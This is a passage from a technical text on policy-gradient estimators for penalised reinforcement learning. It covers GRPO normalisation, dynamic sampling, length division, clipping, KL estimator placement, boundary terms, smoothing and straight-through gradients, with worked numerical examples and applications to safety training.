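Raising λ from 10 to 100 strengthens the push against the violation by only about 1%, but shrinks the gap between success and failure by 90%. Within this group, differences between replies stay proportional to differences in their stated rewards, because every reply has the same divisor. But a group with four successes, four failures and no violation keeps its gap of 2.0, about 66 times the gap here at λ = 100. A high penalty therefore nearly stops the model from learning the task on prompts where a violation occurred, and barely speeds up the fall in the violation rate.

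The multiplier methods from the third section rely on a larger λ strengthening the penalty's effect on the update. If violations stay above target, λ keeps rising, but in normalised groups the advantage of a lone violation among eight replies can't go below −2.65. Omitting the division by the standard deviation removes this limit. Another option is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which Liu and colleagues describe as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. All prompts then share a divisor, so a penalty of 100 stays ten times as large as a penalty of 10 relative to the task reward, although the larger penalty also raises the divisor and so shrinks the whole update.

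### Groups in which every reply fails

Normalisation can also magnify differences that hardly matter. Suppose a graded check gives seven unsafe replies a reward of −8 and an eighth, also unsafe, a reward of −7.9. The eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single safe reply would get in a group with seven unsafe ones.

Secondary rewards cause the same problem. *EFRame* (2025) describes groups in which every answer is wrong and only a secondary reward, such as one for brevity, separates them. GRPO then reinforces a wrong answer for being short. *EFRame* therefore used pass/fail rewards wherever possible, because a group with identical rewards has no advantages to magnify.

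The least bad reply gains even without the division by the standard deviation. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, point out that a failed reply has a positive advantage whenever its reward exceeds a poor group's mean. With rewards of −2, −5, −5 and −8, the mean is −5 and the first reply gets +3. Their remedy is to replace the baseline with

b = max(minimum acceptable reward, group mean).

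If the minimum is 0, the four advantages become −2, −5, −5 and −8. Once the group mean exceeds the minimum, the method is the same as GRPO.

The new baseline changes single updates more than it changes their average. If every reply falls below the minimum, b is a constant, and a constant baseline has no effect on the expected gradient. Take a policy that gives an output worth −2 half the time and one worth −8 otherwise. With b = 0, the average gradient for the milder output's logit is still +1.5, because the worse output loses probability faster. This agrees with the stated objective, under which a milder violation is an improvement. In a single update, however, Garg and colleagues' baseline lowers the probability of every sampled violation and raises that of unsampled replies, including any safe ones. In groups whose mean is near the minimum, the baseline depends nonlinearly on the reply's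 own reward, which introduces some bias.

Garg and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of candidate solutions on a four-level scale. When the model was trained on code and tested on mathematics, it did better with their method than with GRPO. The same was true when it was trained on mathematics and tested on code. This is evidence about generalisation between two kinds of checkable problem, and the result may not hold for unsafe replies.

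### Dropping groups with identical rewards

When all replies to a prompt pass, or all fail, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the group adds nothing to the reward gradient. *DAPO* (2025), a report by ByteDance and Tsinghua University on training a model for competition mathematics, introduces dynamic sampling, which discards these groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full.

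Discarding them doesn't change the direction of the average gradient. Let g be a group's contribution and M the event that its rewards differ. Since g is zero outside M,

E[g | M] = E[g]/P(M).

This holds for the average over all prompts, so every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor. Dynamic sampling therefore leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged, and the groups it discards had no influence before either. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for biasing training towards problems of medium difficulty, because it usually discards groups from very hard and very easy prompts. That criticism does not apply to the weights, but it does apply to the use of computing time, since dynamic sampling, unlike *Reinforce-Ada*, generates no extra replies for a hard prompt to find a success.

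The argument holds only if the baseline makes the advantages zero. Without a baseline, REINFORCE with scores of +1 and −1 lowers the probability of every reply in an all-wrong group, so dropping that group changes the gradient.

*DAPO* reports an ablation that adds changes one at a time to GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model. The earlier changes raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems from 30% to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%, probably because every update contained a full batch of useful groups and so was less noisy. Each update required more replies, but *DAPO* reports that training still reached the same accuracy sooner, because the longest replies take up most of the generation time. The speedup would not hold for very rare violations. If one reply in 10,000 is unsafe, finding each useful group would take about 10,000 replies.

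Dropping groups with identical rewards changes the objective if the loss contains a KL penalty. When the model always passes on a prompt, its replies have zero advantages, but they still contribute KL terms that hold the policy near the reference model. If 80% of groups have identical rewards, dropping them removes those KL terms and makes the reward gradient five times as large, while the average KL term over the remaining prompts doesn't grow by the same factor. The method in *DAPO* doesn't have this side effect because it has no KL term. A program that keeps the KL term can avoid the side effect by computing that term on all groups before discarding any.

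### Dividing by the length of the reply

GRPO averages over the tokens of each reply. If a reply has L tokens, this multiplies its contribution by 1/L, and with a fixed baseline b the update averages

E[((r − b)/L)∇log p] = ∇E[r/L] − b∇E[1/L].

The first term favours short replies that pass. The second lowers the average of 1/L and so favours longer replies, whether or not they pass. The contribution of a constant baseline normally averages to zero, but here the factor 1/L prevents that.

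Dividing by length can change the gradient's direction enough to make a failing reply more likely. For example, suppose a policy has three possible replies. The first passes, has 1,000 tokens and has probability 0.2. The other two fail and have probability 0.4 each, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. With the mean reward of 0.2 as baseline, the gradient with respect to the logits without length division is (0.16, −0.08, −0.08), so both failures become less likely. With length division, it is proportional to (0.304, −0.512, 0.208), so the long failure becomes more likely. This happens because the short failure gets ten times the penalty per token, and some of the probability it loses goes to the long one.

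Liu and colleagues proposed that this bias partly explains a widely reported trend in which models write longer and longer replies during training and appear to be learning to reflect. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by reply length or by the standard deviation. Replies lengthened under both methods while the reward rose, but only the GRPO replies kept lengthening after the gains had slowed. Wrong answers on the test problems were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, at similar accuracy. The team also found that all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected divide by reply length, although the PPO formula doesn't.

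This experiment changed two things at once, which also changed the step size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that no longer dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight with one success. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides separate evidence for the length effect by comparing two versions of supervised fine-tuning on sampled replies. The version that also trained on wrong replies, with the penalty spread over their tokens, produced longer outputs than the version that trained only on correct replies.

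Length division is a concern in safety training because it weakens the per-token penalty on long, detailed harmful answers. Each token of a 1,000-token harmful answer receives a twentieth of the penalty given to each token of a 50-token one. Liu and colleagues instead divide by a constant, such as the maximum length. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so they all count equally. This change raised accuracy by only one point, but the paper also reports more stable training and healthier growth in response length.

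Suk and Duan (2026) defend length division in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*. They prove that training on pass/fail rewards converges if the step size stays below a threshold that depends on how large ∇log p can get. Above that threshold, they construct an example in which the pass rate falls to zero even though every update points in a direction that should improve the policy. A long reply adds up the gradients of many tokens, so it needs a smaller step, and dividing by length provides one. Their theory also predicts that the pass rate can stall below 100% at a fixed learning rate.

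The argument supports smaller steps for prompts with long replies, but it doesn't require a weaker penalty for the longer of two failures on the same prompt. Dividing each group by its average length would probably keep most of the stability and treat the replies within a group nearly equally.

### Clipping and outdated samples

Generating replies is slow, so training programs often make several updates from each batch. *DAPO* reports making 16. After the first update, the replies no longer come from the policy being trained, so the average of the advantage times ∇log p no longer equals the policy gradient.

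In the three-output example with λ = 1, suppose the sampling copy has the original probabilities (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and the training copy has moved to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). The uncorrected update averages (0.33, 0.03, −0.36), which is the gradient for the sampling copy. The correct gradient for the training copy is (0.32, −0.08, −0.24). The safe but worthless output has a score of 0, below the new average of 0.2, so its probability should fall, but the uncorrected update raises it on average.

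Importance sampling, with the sampling copy as the proposal, would correct this, but its weights are erratic for long replies. PPO and GRPO therefore use each token's own probability ratio ρ, training copy over sampling copy, which ignores how the probability of the preceding text has changed. They also replace ρA, where A is the advantage, with

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where clip limits ρ to the given range and ε is usually 0.2. The gradient for a token becomes zero once ρ exceeds 1.2 with a positive advantage or falls below 0.8 with a negative one. In the example, the three ratios are 1.33, 1.33 and 0.5, and the advantages from the old samples are 1.1, 0.1 and −0.9. All three outputs have passed their limits, so the clipped gradient is zero.

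Clipping thus replaces a gradient that points in the wrong direction with a zero gradient. It has no effect on the first update from a batch, because every ratio is then 1. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) note this for their own single-update training in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*. Clipping also limits how quickly a penalty can act. However large the penalty, the gradient for a token in an unsafe reply stops once training on a batch has cut that token's probability by roughly 20%.

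The upper limit restricts rare tokens the most. *DAPO* gives the example of two tokens with probabilities 0.01 and 0.9. At ε = 0.2, the first can rise only to 0.012, while the limit for the second is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities cannot exceed 1. If a refusal starts with a token of probability 0.01, that token would take about 22 batches to reach 0.5. Raising the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 shortens this to about 16. *DAPO* made this change, which slowed the loss of variety in the model's replies, and accuracy rose from 36% to 38%. The lower limit stayed at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push some tokens to probability zero. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the same limits by default, along with dynamic sampling and division by the standard deviation.

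In *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested for bias by training on random rewards. All policies are equally good under random rewards, so the true gradient is zero and accuracy should stay flat on average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with four methods. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and under REBEL, which updates the policy by solving a regression problem. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and damaged it with another.

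They then replaced the language model with a two-armed bandit, a problem with only two actions, and gave both actions the same average reward. GRPO drifted towards whichever action was more likely at the start, but REINFORCE didn't.

Clipping is a plausible cause of the drift. If the rewards of both actions have the same distribution, their normalised advantages have the same average, so normalisation alone does not explain it. If one action has probability 0.9, updates with a positive advantage can raise it to 1, a ratio of 1.11, without reaching the upper limit of 1.2, while updates with a negative advantage stop at 0.72. An action with probability 0.1 is held between 0.08 and 0.12. Over repeated updates on a batch, clipping therefore limits decreases in the common action's probability but not increases. In safety training, a check whose results are mostly noise could therefore reinforce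 whatever the model already does most often.

A loss of variety doesn't by itself prove that the estimator is biased. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found that GRPO concentrates on correct answers that the original model already favoured. With 64 attempts per problem, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 59.7% of problems on average before training and 46.2% after. Part of their explanation is that likely replies appear more often in a group and so receive more of the total update. The exact gradient also gives likely replies more of the update, because it changes each logit in proportion to its output's probability. Their reweighting raised the figure to 57.5%, partly by departing from the gradient of expected reward.

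The sampling and training copies can differ even when a program makes one update per batch. Many systems generate replies with separate software, whose rounding can give slightly different probabilities for the same parameters. Asynchronous systems also let generation run several updates behind training to save time. All the replies are then outdated, including those used for the first update, and the KL penalty matters for stability.

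### The KL penalty and its estimators

The KL divergence from the policy p to the reference model p_ref is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the policy's own replies. Programs estimate it from samples, usually with one of two estimators. With r = p_ref/p for a sampled token, they are

K1 = −log r

K3 = r − 1 − log r.

The k1 and k3 estimators of the KL divergence both have the correct average, but k3 is never negative and usually has lower variance. However, training uses the gradient of the KL divergence, and differentiating an unbiased estimator of the divergence doesn't necessarily give an unbiased estimate of its gradient.

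Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare two places for the estimate. In the reward, it is a number that multiplies ∇log p, and the program doesn't differentiate it. In the loss, the program differentiates the estimate itself. The correct gradient has a part for each place:

∇E[log(p/p_ref)] = E[log(p/p_ref)∇log p] + E[∇log p].

The last term is zero by the same identity that keeps constant baselines from biasing the gradient, so the first term is the whole gradient. Placing K1 in the reward gives this first term, but placing it in the loss gives only the last term. The penalty then contributes nothing to the gradient on average, whatever its weight β, but adds noise.

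GRPO normally puts K3 in the loss. Its expected gradient is −E[r∇log p], which is the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy, computed token by token. This divergence heavily penalises the policy for giving low probability to outputs that are common under the reference model. If the reference model gives an unsafe one-token reply half the time and training has reduced the policy's rate to 0.1%, the gradient back towards the reference model is 72 times as large as that of the intended KL penalty.

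Almost all of that pull comes from the rare occasions when the policy samples the unsafe reply, for which r is 500. With β = 0.005, putting K3 in the loss adds about +2.5 to the coefficient of ∇log p for that sample. This nearly cancels the advantage of −2.65 that a sample receives when it is the only violation in a group of eight. Putting K1 in the reward instead would add about 0.03 to the sample's reward. A developer who uses GRPO to remove a behaviour inherited from the reference model may therefore find that the KL term preserves it.

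Shah and colleagues first checked the theory on a small model of yes/no sequences, for which they could calculate the exact KL gradient. Only placing K1 in the reward gave a gradient estimate with low bias. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using fresh samples, a leave-one-out baseline and four values of β from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | Gradient | Training on fresh samples |
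|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Unbiased | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward worked better than putting K3 in the loss for both models. The relative gain averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on university-level physics, chemistry and biology questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% respectively for Llama. Smaller values of β gave better results under both arrangements, so performance on these tasks depends more on accuracy than on closeness to the reference model. A safety developer may value that closeness for its own sake, but the experiments didn't evaluate it as a goal.

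The stability of K3 in the loss shows that a biased gradient need not be erratic. On average, K3's gradient is that of a different but sensible penalty at each token. K1 in the loss does not systematically push the model towards a wrong target, but its noise apparently disrupted training.

In asynchronous training, all four arrangements are biased, because the samples come from an older copy of the policy. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic game at three high levels of asynchrony, with β = 0.005. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, with K1 in the loss, or with K3 in the reward, but stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss. These last two arrangements were also stable in a similar run with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, where K1 in the reward scored higher on every evaluation. Shah and colleagues also note that periodically resetting the reference model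 to the current policy can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL penalty.

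## Boundary terms and smoothing for continuous variables

A developer training a controller with continuous actions often knows the slope of the reward on both sides of a limit and where the limit is. The score-function estimator uses neither. The pathwise gradient uses the slope but omits the effect of samples that cross the limit, so in the running example it returns +1 instead of −1.42. A program can correct this error by computing the missing boundary term and adding it, or by replacing the step with a gradual rise, which removes the boundary term but slightly changes the objective.

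### Differentiating over a region that moves

In one dimension, Leibniz's rule gives the derivative of an integral whose limits depend on θ:

d/dθ ∫ₐᵇ f(ε, θ) dε = ∫ₐᵇ ∂f/∂θ dε + f(b, θ) b′(θ) − f(a, θ) a′(θ).

The first term is the change inside the region. The other two are what the region gains or loses as its ends move.

In the running example, z = θ + ε exceeds 1 when the noise ε exceeds 1 − θ. The expected reward is therefore the sum of two integrals that meet at this edge:

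Suppose an action x = θ + ε, where the noise ε has density φ, earns a reward of x, minus a penalty λ if x exceeds 1. The expected reward J(θ) is then the integral ∫ (θ + ε)φ(ε) dε over ε < 1 − θ, plus ∫ (θ + ε − λ)φ(ε) dε over ε > 1 − θ.

Inside both regions the reward has slope 1, which gives the pathwise gradient of +1. As θ rises, the edge moves left at speed 1. The first integral loses φ(1 − θ), because the reward just below the limit is 1, and the second gains (1 − λ)φ(1 − θ). Together these changes add up to −λφ(1 − θ), or −2.42 at θ = 0. A boundary term always combines the size of the jump, the density of the noise at the edge, and the speed at which the edge moves.

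With several noise variables, the edge becomes a surface. Lee and colleagues proved the general rule for variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to a complicated one by maximising an average called the evidence lower bound. Suppose the output z = g(ε, θ) can fall in regions D₁ to D_K, and the quantity to average is a smooth function R_k(ε, θ) within region k. If q(ε) is the density of the noise, then

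∇J(θ) = E[Σ_k 1[z ∈ D_k] ∇R_k(ε, θ)] + Σ_k ∫ q(ε) R_k(ε, θ) V(ε, θ) · n dS.

The first part is the pathwise gradient within each region. The second is an integral over each region's surface in noise space, where n is the outward normal and V is the surface's velocity, defined as the rate at which the noise value that produces a fixed output z changes with θ. For z = θ + ε, V is −1. Two neighbouring regions have opposite normals on the surface they share, so only the difference between their values remains. The proof combines a version of Leibniz's rule for moving regions with the divergence theorem, which converts an integral over a region into one over its surface.

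One might expect the surface integral to vanish, since the outputs on a boundary have probability zero. Lee and colleagues refute this with a small model. A hidden quantity z has a standard normal distribution, and a measurement of it is normal with standard deviation 1, centred on 5 if z is positive and on −2 otherwise. The measurement comes out as 0, and the task is to fit a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1 to the plausible values of z. A reading of 0 is much more likely if z is negative, so the quantity being averaged drops by 10.5 as z passes 0 from below. The pathwise gradient averages −θ, but the true gradient is

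−θ − 10.5 φ(θ).

At θ = 0 the pathwise gradient is 0 and the true gradient is about −4.19. Training on the pathwise gradient converges to θ = 0, where half of the fitted distribution is on the implausible side and the lower bound is −8.17. The optimum is near θ = −1.45, where the bound is −4.74.

### Sampling the boundary

Ordinary samples land exactly on a boundary with probability zero, so estimating the surface integral takes a separate procedure. Lee and colleagues give one for flat boundaries, where the noise satisfies a · ε = c and its components are independent:

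1. Choose a component with a non-zero coefficient in a, and draw all the others as usual.
2. Solve for the value of the chosen component that puts the point on the boundary.
3. Multiply the jump at that point by the chosen component's density there and by the speed at which the boundary moves along that component.

For example, suppose a policy takes two actions, θ + ε₁ and θ + ε₂, and receives a penalty of 10 if their sum exceeds 2. At θ = 0 the boundary is ε₁ + ε₂ = 2. The program draws ε₁, sets ε₂ = 2 − ε₁ and records −10 · 2 · φ(2 − ε₁). The factor of 2 is there because increasing θ raises both actions, so the boundary moves along ε₂ by twice the change in θ. The average is −2.08, which is the exact gradient of the penalty. The standard deviation per sample is 2.3, compared with 7.3 for the score-function estimate of the same term without a baseline.

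The running example has only one noise component, so there is nothing to draw in step 1. The boundary term is the formula −λφ(1 − θ), and adding it to the pathwise gradient gives −1.42 with no sampling noise. The formula works equally well when violations are rare, because it uses the known location of the limit and doesn't need samples that cross it. At θ = −2.46 with λ = 1,000, it gives the penalty's gradient as −1, while the estimate from ordinary sampling had a standard deviation of 61.

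A program with many if-statements can divide the noise space into a huge number of regions, so Lee and colleagues add up the integrals by boundary instead of by region. Exactly two regions meet at almost every point on a boundary, so the program only has to evaluate the values on the boundary's two sides. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of if-statements, but sampling one boundary at random in each step can reduce it. The estimator is unbiased because each surface integral equals the average that the procedure computes. This version requires a smooth, one-to-one map from noise to outputs, a fixed number of random variables, no loops, and boundaries that are flat in noise space.

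The team compared three estimators on models of room temperature, text-message counts and influenza deaths. The table shows the average variance and computing time of the team's own estimator relative to those of the score-function estimator. These results are for one sample per step and the smaller of two step sizes.

| Model | Random variables | If-statements | Relative variance | Relative time per step |
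|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 41 | 80 | 0.000002 | 3.6 |
| Text messages | 3 | 37 | 0.03 | 5.1 |
| Influenza | 37 | 24 | 0.005 | 14 |

The reduction in variance far outweighs the extra time. On the last two models, the boundary term added almost no noise to the pathwise gradient. On the temperature model it raised the variance about 400-fold, but from an extremely low level. Without the boundary term, the pathwise gradient converged to a worse solution on that model, which Lee and colleagues tentatively attribute to its bias. The larger step size made the score-function runs unstable on two of the three models.

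### Where the boundary is known

Boundary sampling is routine in differentiable rendering, the branch of computer graphics that computes how an image changes with the scene. A renderer computes the brightness of a point by integrating the light arriving from all directions. If an object partly blocks a lamp, the incoming light jumps at the object's silhouette, which moves with the object. Zeng, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *A Survey on Physics-based Differentiable Rendering*, write the derivative as an interior integral plus a boundary integral, which multiplies the jump by the silhouette's speed and integrates along the silhouette. Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, presents what he believes is the first general-purpose differentiable ray tracer to handle these jumps correctly. It samples points on the edges of the triangles that make up each object, because the jumps in these scenes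 always lie on those edges.

Finding the silhouettes again at every bounce of light is slow. According to Zeng and colleagues, later methods pick an edge first and trace a light path from it towards both the lamp and the camera. Other methods change the variables of integration to avoid sampling boundaries.

The boundaries are also known for a controller with a speed limit, a joint limit or a flat wall. But the verdict of a pass/fail check on text doesn't show which values of the random noise would put the output exactly at the threshold. Tokens are also discrete, so a reply can't move gradually towards the threshold, and it has a probability instead of a density there. Even if a classifier compares a continuous score with a cut-off, changing the language model's parameters doesn't change the score of a sampled reply until one of its tokens changes.

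Lee and colleagues suggest a way around this for discrete variables but leave it for future research. The Gumbel-max method adds random noise to every logit and picks the token with the largest result. This turns the choice into a series of if-statements with flat boundaries, one for each pair of tokens. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 1.25 billion pairs at every position in the text, and evaluating the jump at a boundary would require completing and scoring two replies.

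### Smoothing the step

Curved boundaries are harder to sample because there may be no formula for the missing component. In *Functional Gradient Flows for Constrained Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) move a set of points to match a distribution confined to a region, which requires estimating such a surface integral. They approximate it using the points inside the region within a distance h of its boundary, and divide by h. In the running example at θ = 0 with h = 0.1, about 2.54% of samples lie between 0.9 and 1. Dividing by 0.1 and multiplying by −10 gives −2.54, close to the exact −2.42.

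The same figure is the average pathwise gradient of a penalty that rises in a straight line from 0 at z = 0.9 to 10 at z = 1. Counting samples near the edge is therefore equivalent to replacing the step with a ramp, which is a form of smoothing. A common choice is a smooth S-shaped curve, such as the normal cumulative function:

1[z > 1] becomes Φ((z − 1)/h),

where h is the smoothing width. Each sample then contributes

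1 − (λ/h) φ((z − 1)/h),

which averages

1 − (λ/s) φ((1 − θ)/s), with s = √(1 + h²).

This is the exact gradient of the smoothed objective. It is also the gradient we would get from the hard check if we added normal noise with standard deviation h to z in the check but not in the speed reward. The table compares several widths for λ = 10.

| Width h | Gradient at θ = 0 | Standard deviation per sample | Gradient at θ = 1 | Policy settles at θ |
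|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard penalty | −1.42 | | −2.99 | −0.66 |
| 0.1 | −1.42 | 7.9 | −2.97 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | −1.39 | 2.8 | −2.57 | −0.78 |
| 2 | −0.61 | 0.38 | −0.78 | −1.41 |

The standard deviations are for θ = 0. For small widths h, the bias from smoothing is roughly −λh²/2 times the curvature of the bell curve at the limit. At θ = 0, the limit happens to lie exactly one standard deviation from the centre, where the curvature is zero, so smoothing with h = 0.5 has almost no bias. At θ = 1, the limit lies at the centre, and the same width has a bias of 0.42.

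The variance grows roughly as 1/h when the smoothing width h is small. Only samples within a few widths of the limit contribute to the penalty's gradient, and their share is proportional to h. Each contributes a slope proportional to 1/h, so the average squared slope is proportional to h · 1/h² = 1/h. Halving a small width cuts the bias by a factor of four and doubles the number of samples needed for a given standard error.

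Smoothing offers little benefit in this example. With a width of 0.1, its estimate is noisier than that of the score-function estimator even without a baseline, whose standard deviation is 5.15. Smoothing becomes more attractive when there are many noise inputs. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the score-function estimator by a quantity proportional to the number of time steps times the number of control inputs. The variance of the pathwise gradient depends instead on how steep the costs and dynamics are, so it can stay low in a long task if neither is steep.

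A wide smoothing curve can also change where training ends. With λ = 10, it makes the policy more cautious because part of the penalty applies before the limit. It can make the policy less cautious when λ = 5. Training with the hard penalty can then settle at θ = −0.18, but with h = 2 the smoothed penalty's slope never exceeds 0.89, which is too little to offset the +1 from speed. The smoothed gradient is therefore positive everywhere, and training keeps pushing θ further beyond the limit. A developer should measure the violation rate with the hard check before relying on a width.

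Khajwal and colleagues prove that shrinking the width solves this problem under certain conditions. They replace each if-statement in a program with a mixture of its two branches, weighted by a smooth curve of width h. They show that stochastic gradient descent with pathwise gradients is correct for the smoothed problem at any fixed width. As the width goes to zero, the smoothed objective converges uniformly to the original, meaning that the largest gap between them over all permitted parameters goes to zero. In the running example, the gap is at most 0.012 for h = 0.1 but reaches 1.85 for h = 2.

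The convergence result requires that the tested quantity almost never equals the threshold. Khajwal and colleagues give the example of a program that returns θ² + 1 if 0 < 0 and (θ − 1)² otherwise. The first branch never runs, so the minimum is at θ = 1. Smoothing gives each branch a weight of ½ at every smoothing width, which moves the minimum to θ = ½. The result also requires that the parameters affect the test only through a smooth, one-to-one transformation of random noise. If a program tests θ itself, the original objective has a jump, and no sequence of smooth objectives can converge to it uniformly.

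The theorem concerns the value of the objective. If the gap is at most 0.01 everywhere, the best setting for the smoothed problem achieves a value within 0.02 of the best possible, but gradient training may stop at a local optimum. The theorem also doesn't cover a schedule that narrows the curve during training, because each run uses one fixed width. Khajwal and colleagues report that in their experiments, training converged about as well as with the boundary-sampling estimator, steps were faster, and variance was orders of magnitude lower after accounting for computing time.

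### Gradients from simulators

Robotics developers often use smoothing without having chosen it, because it is built into their simulators. Differentiable simulators compute the derivatives of simulated physics, and *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) lists Brax, MuJoCo's MJX version, DiffTaichi, and NVIDIA's Warp and Newton among current ones. According to Suh and colleagues, many simulators model hard contact as stiff springs, or replace the abrupt reversal of friction with a steep ramp. The resulting motion is continuous, so the pathwise gradient is unbiased in principle, but with narrow ramps it has the empirical bias described in the first section.

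If we smooth the running example with h = 0.001, about 78% of batches of 100 samples have no sample within five widths of the limit. These batches give an estimate of almost exactly +1, with hardly any scatter between samples. A single sample exactly at the limit would instead pull the batch's estimate down to about −39. For friction, Suh and colleagues show that the variance grows in inverse proportion to the ramp's width.

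Such errors can slow training and also lead it to a different solution. In one of Suh and colleagues' tasks, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Training with the pathwise gradient increased the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and then couldn't recover. Training with the score-function estimator settled at a safe distance from the point where the ball would miss, because some samples missed the bar and lowered the average reward. In another task, where one object pushed another through a spring, the pathwise gradient worked better with a soft spring, but the score-function estimator worked better when the spring was 100 times as stiff.

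Suh and colleagues combine the two estimates as

α · pathwise + (1 − α) · score-function, with α between 0 and 1.

They choose α to minimise the variance of the mixture, subject to a limit on its error:

e + αB ≤ γ.

Here B is the distance between the two estimates, e is a confidence bound on the error of the score-function estimate, and γ is the error the developer will tolerate. If the bound e holds with a given probability, the mixture is within γ of the true gradient with at least that probability. If e exceeds γ, the method uses the score-function estimate alone.

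In the running example at θ = 0, the pathwise estimate has no variance, so the method gives it as much weight as the constraint allows. With 1,000 samples and the best constant baseline, the score-function estimate has a standard error of about 0.1, so we might take e = 0.2. If γ = 0.5, the largest allowed weight is (0.5 − 0.2)/2.42 = 0.12, and the mixture averages −1.12, with its bias limited to 0.30. On a simulated tennis task with 21 parameters and 200 time steps, the mixture and the score-function estimator both found policies that returned the balls, while policies trained with the pathwise gradient still missed many of them. The mixture converged slightly faster than the score-function estimator.

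Onoda and colleagues found this method hard to tune. The values of γ that they used ranged from 0.005 to 100 million across tasks, and with ten samples on one task the method relied entirely on the score-function estimate. They propose a test that compares how much the rewards vary with how much their slopes vary. It trusts the pathwise gradient only if

variance of slopes + tolerance ≥ 2(1 − c) · (variance of rewards)/σ² − 2 · (mean slope)²,

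where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and c sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic. For an exactly quadratic reward and c = 0, the two sides are equal apart from the tolerance. A jump makes the rewards vary without affecting the slopes. In the running example at θ = 0, the slopes have no variance and the rewards have a variance of 9.5. With c = 0.3 the right-hand side is 11.3, so the test rejects the pathwise gradient. Without the penalty it would be −0.6, and the gradient would pass.

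The value c = 0.3 worked in all the tasks on which Onoda and colleagues compared the two methods, and anything from 0.1 to 0.9 gave similar results. The test works only if the batch contains samples from both sides of the jump, so it can't detect a rare violation that doesn't occur in any sample. The team's good results without such a test, mentioned in the first section, came partly from two simulated walking robots whose contact with the ground was 10 and 50 times as stiff as usual. Even contact that stiff is steep but continuous, so it is easier to handle than a fixed penalty.

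### Programs with random branches

Some programs have the parameter inside a calculation instead of in a probability distribution. For example, θ may set how strongly a controller reacts to gusts of wind whose distribution is fixed. The probability of a gust doesn't depend on θ, so its log-probability has no gradient in θ. The generalised likelihood ratio method uses integration by parts to move the derivative from the reward to the noise density. If z = g(ε, θ) and the noise has density q(ε), let u = (∂g/∂θ)/(∂g/∂ε), which is the change in ε that affects z as much as a unit change in θ. Then

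∇J(θ) = E[R(z) w(ε)], with w(ε) = −(1/q) · d(uq)/dε.

The reward can be discontinuous because the formula never differentiates it. With normal noise, z = θ + ε gives u = 1 and w = ε, which is the score-function estimator again, and z = θε gives the weight (ε² − 1)/θ. The method requires ∂g/∂ε to be non-zero and the product Ruq to vanish at the ends of the noise's range. The product does not vanish in the textbook example from the first section, where z is uniform between 0 and θ and the reward is z itself.

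*Automatic Differentiation of Programs with Discrete Randomness* (Arya, Schauer and colleagues, 2022) introduced stochastic automatic differentiation, which handles programs that make discrete random choices. Suppose a program picks an unsafe option with probability p and a safe one otherwise. Raising p by a tiny amount δ turns a share δ/(1 − p) of the safe choices into unsafe ones. After a safe choice, the method therefore also computes the reward for the unsafe option and records the change in reward divided by 1 − p. With p = 0.4 and a penalty of 10 for the unsafe option, it records −16.7 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. The average is −10, the exact derivative of the expected reward with respect to p.

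Arya and colleagues automate this bookkeeping for whole programs and report unbiased estimates with low variance. They demonstrate it on random processes that move between discrete states, on the Game of Life, and on a particle filter, which tracks a hidden state with a set of weighted guesses. The variance stays low when the alternative run remains similar to the original. In a language model, changing one token can change everything after it, so the two replies would probably soon have little in common. Each alternative would also need a new continuation and another safety check.

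## Straight-through and relaxed gradients for discrete choices

The estimators in this section run only the sampled choice, unlike stochastic automatic differentiation. They use the slope of the reward at that choice to predict the alternatives' rewards. These predictions can have the wrong size or sign. But one backward pass gives a prediction for every alternative, so these estimators often need far fewer samples than the score-function estimator.

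### The straight-through estimator

Suppose a program picks one of n options with probabilities π = softmax(θ). It stores the pick as a one-hot vector D, which has a 1 in the chosen position and 0 everywhere else, and passes D to a differentiable function f. The straight-through estimator has four steps:

1. Compute π and draw D from it.
2. Pass on D + π − sg(π), where sg stands for "stop gradient" and makes backpropagation treat a value as a constant.
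3. Evaluate f. Since π − sg(π) is zero, f receives exactly the hard choice D.
4. Backpropagate. D and sg(π) count as constants, so the gradient reaches θ only through π.

The estimate is therefore the slope of f at the sampled choice times the derivative of the probabilities:

(∂f(D)/∂D) · (dπ/dθ).

A yes/no choice is enough to show the bias. Let z be 1 with probability p = 0.3 and 0 otherwise, and let f(z) = (z − 0.45)² be a cost that training should lower. The expected cost is pf(1) + (1 − p)f(0), so its derivative in p is

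f(1) − f(0) = 0.3025 − 0.2025 = 0.1,

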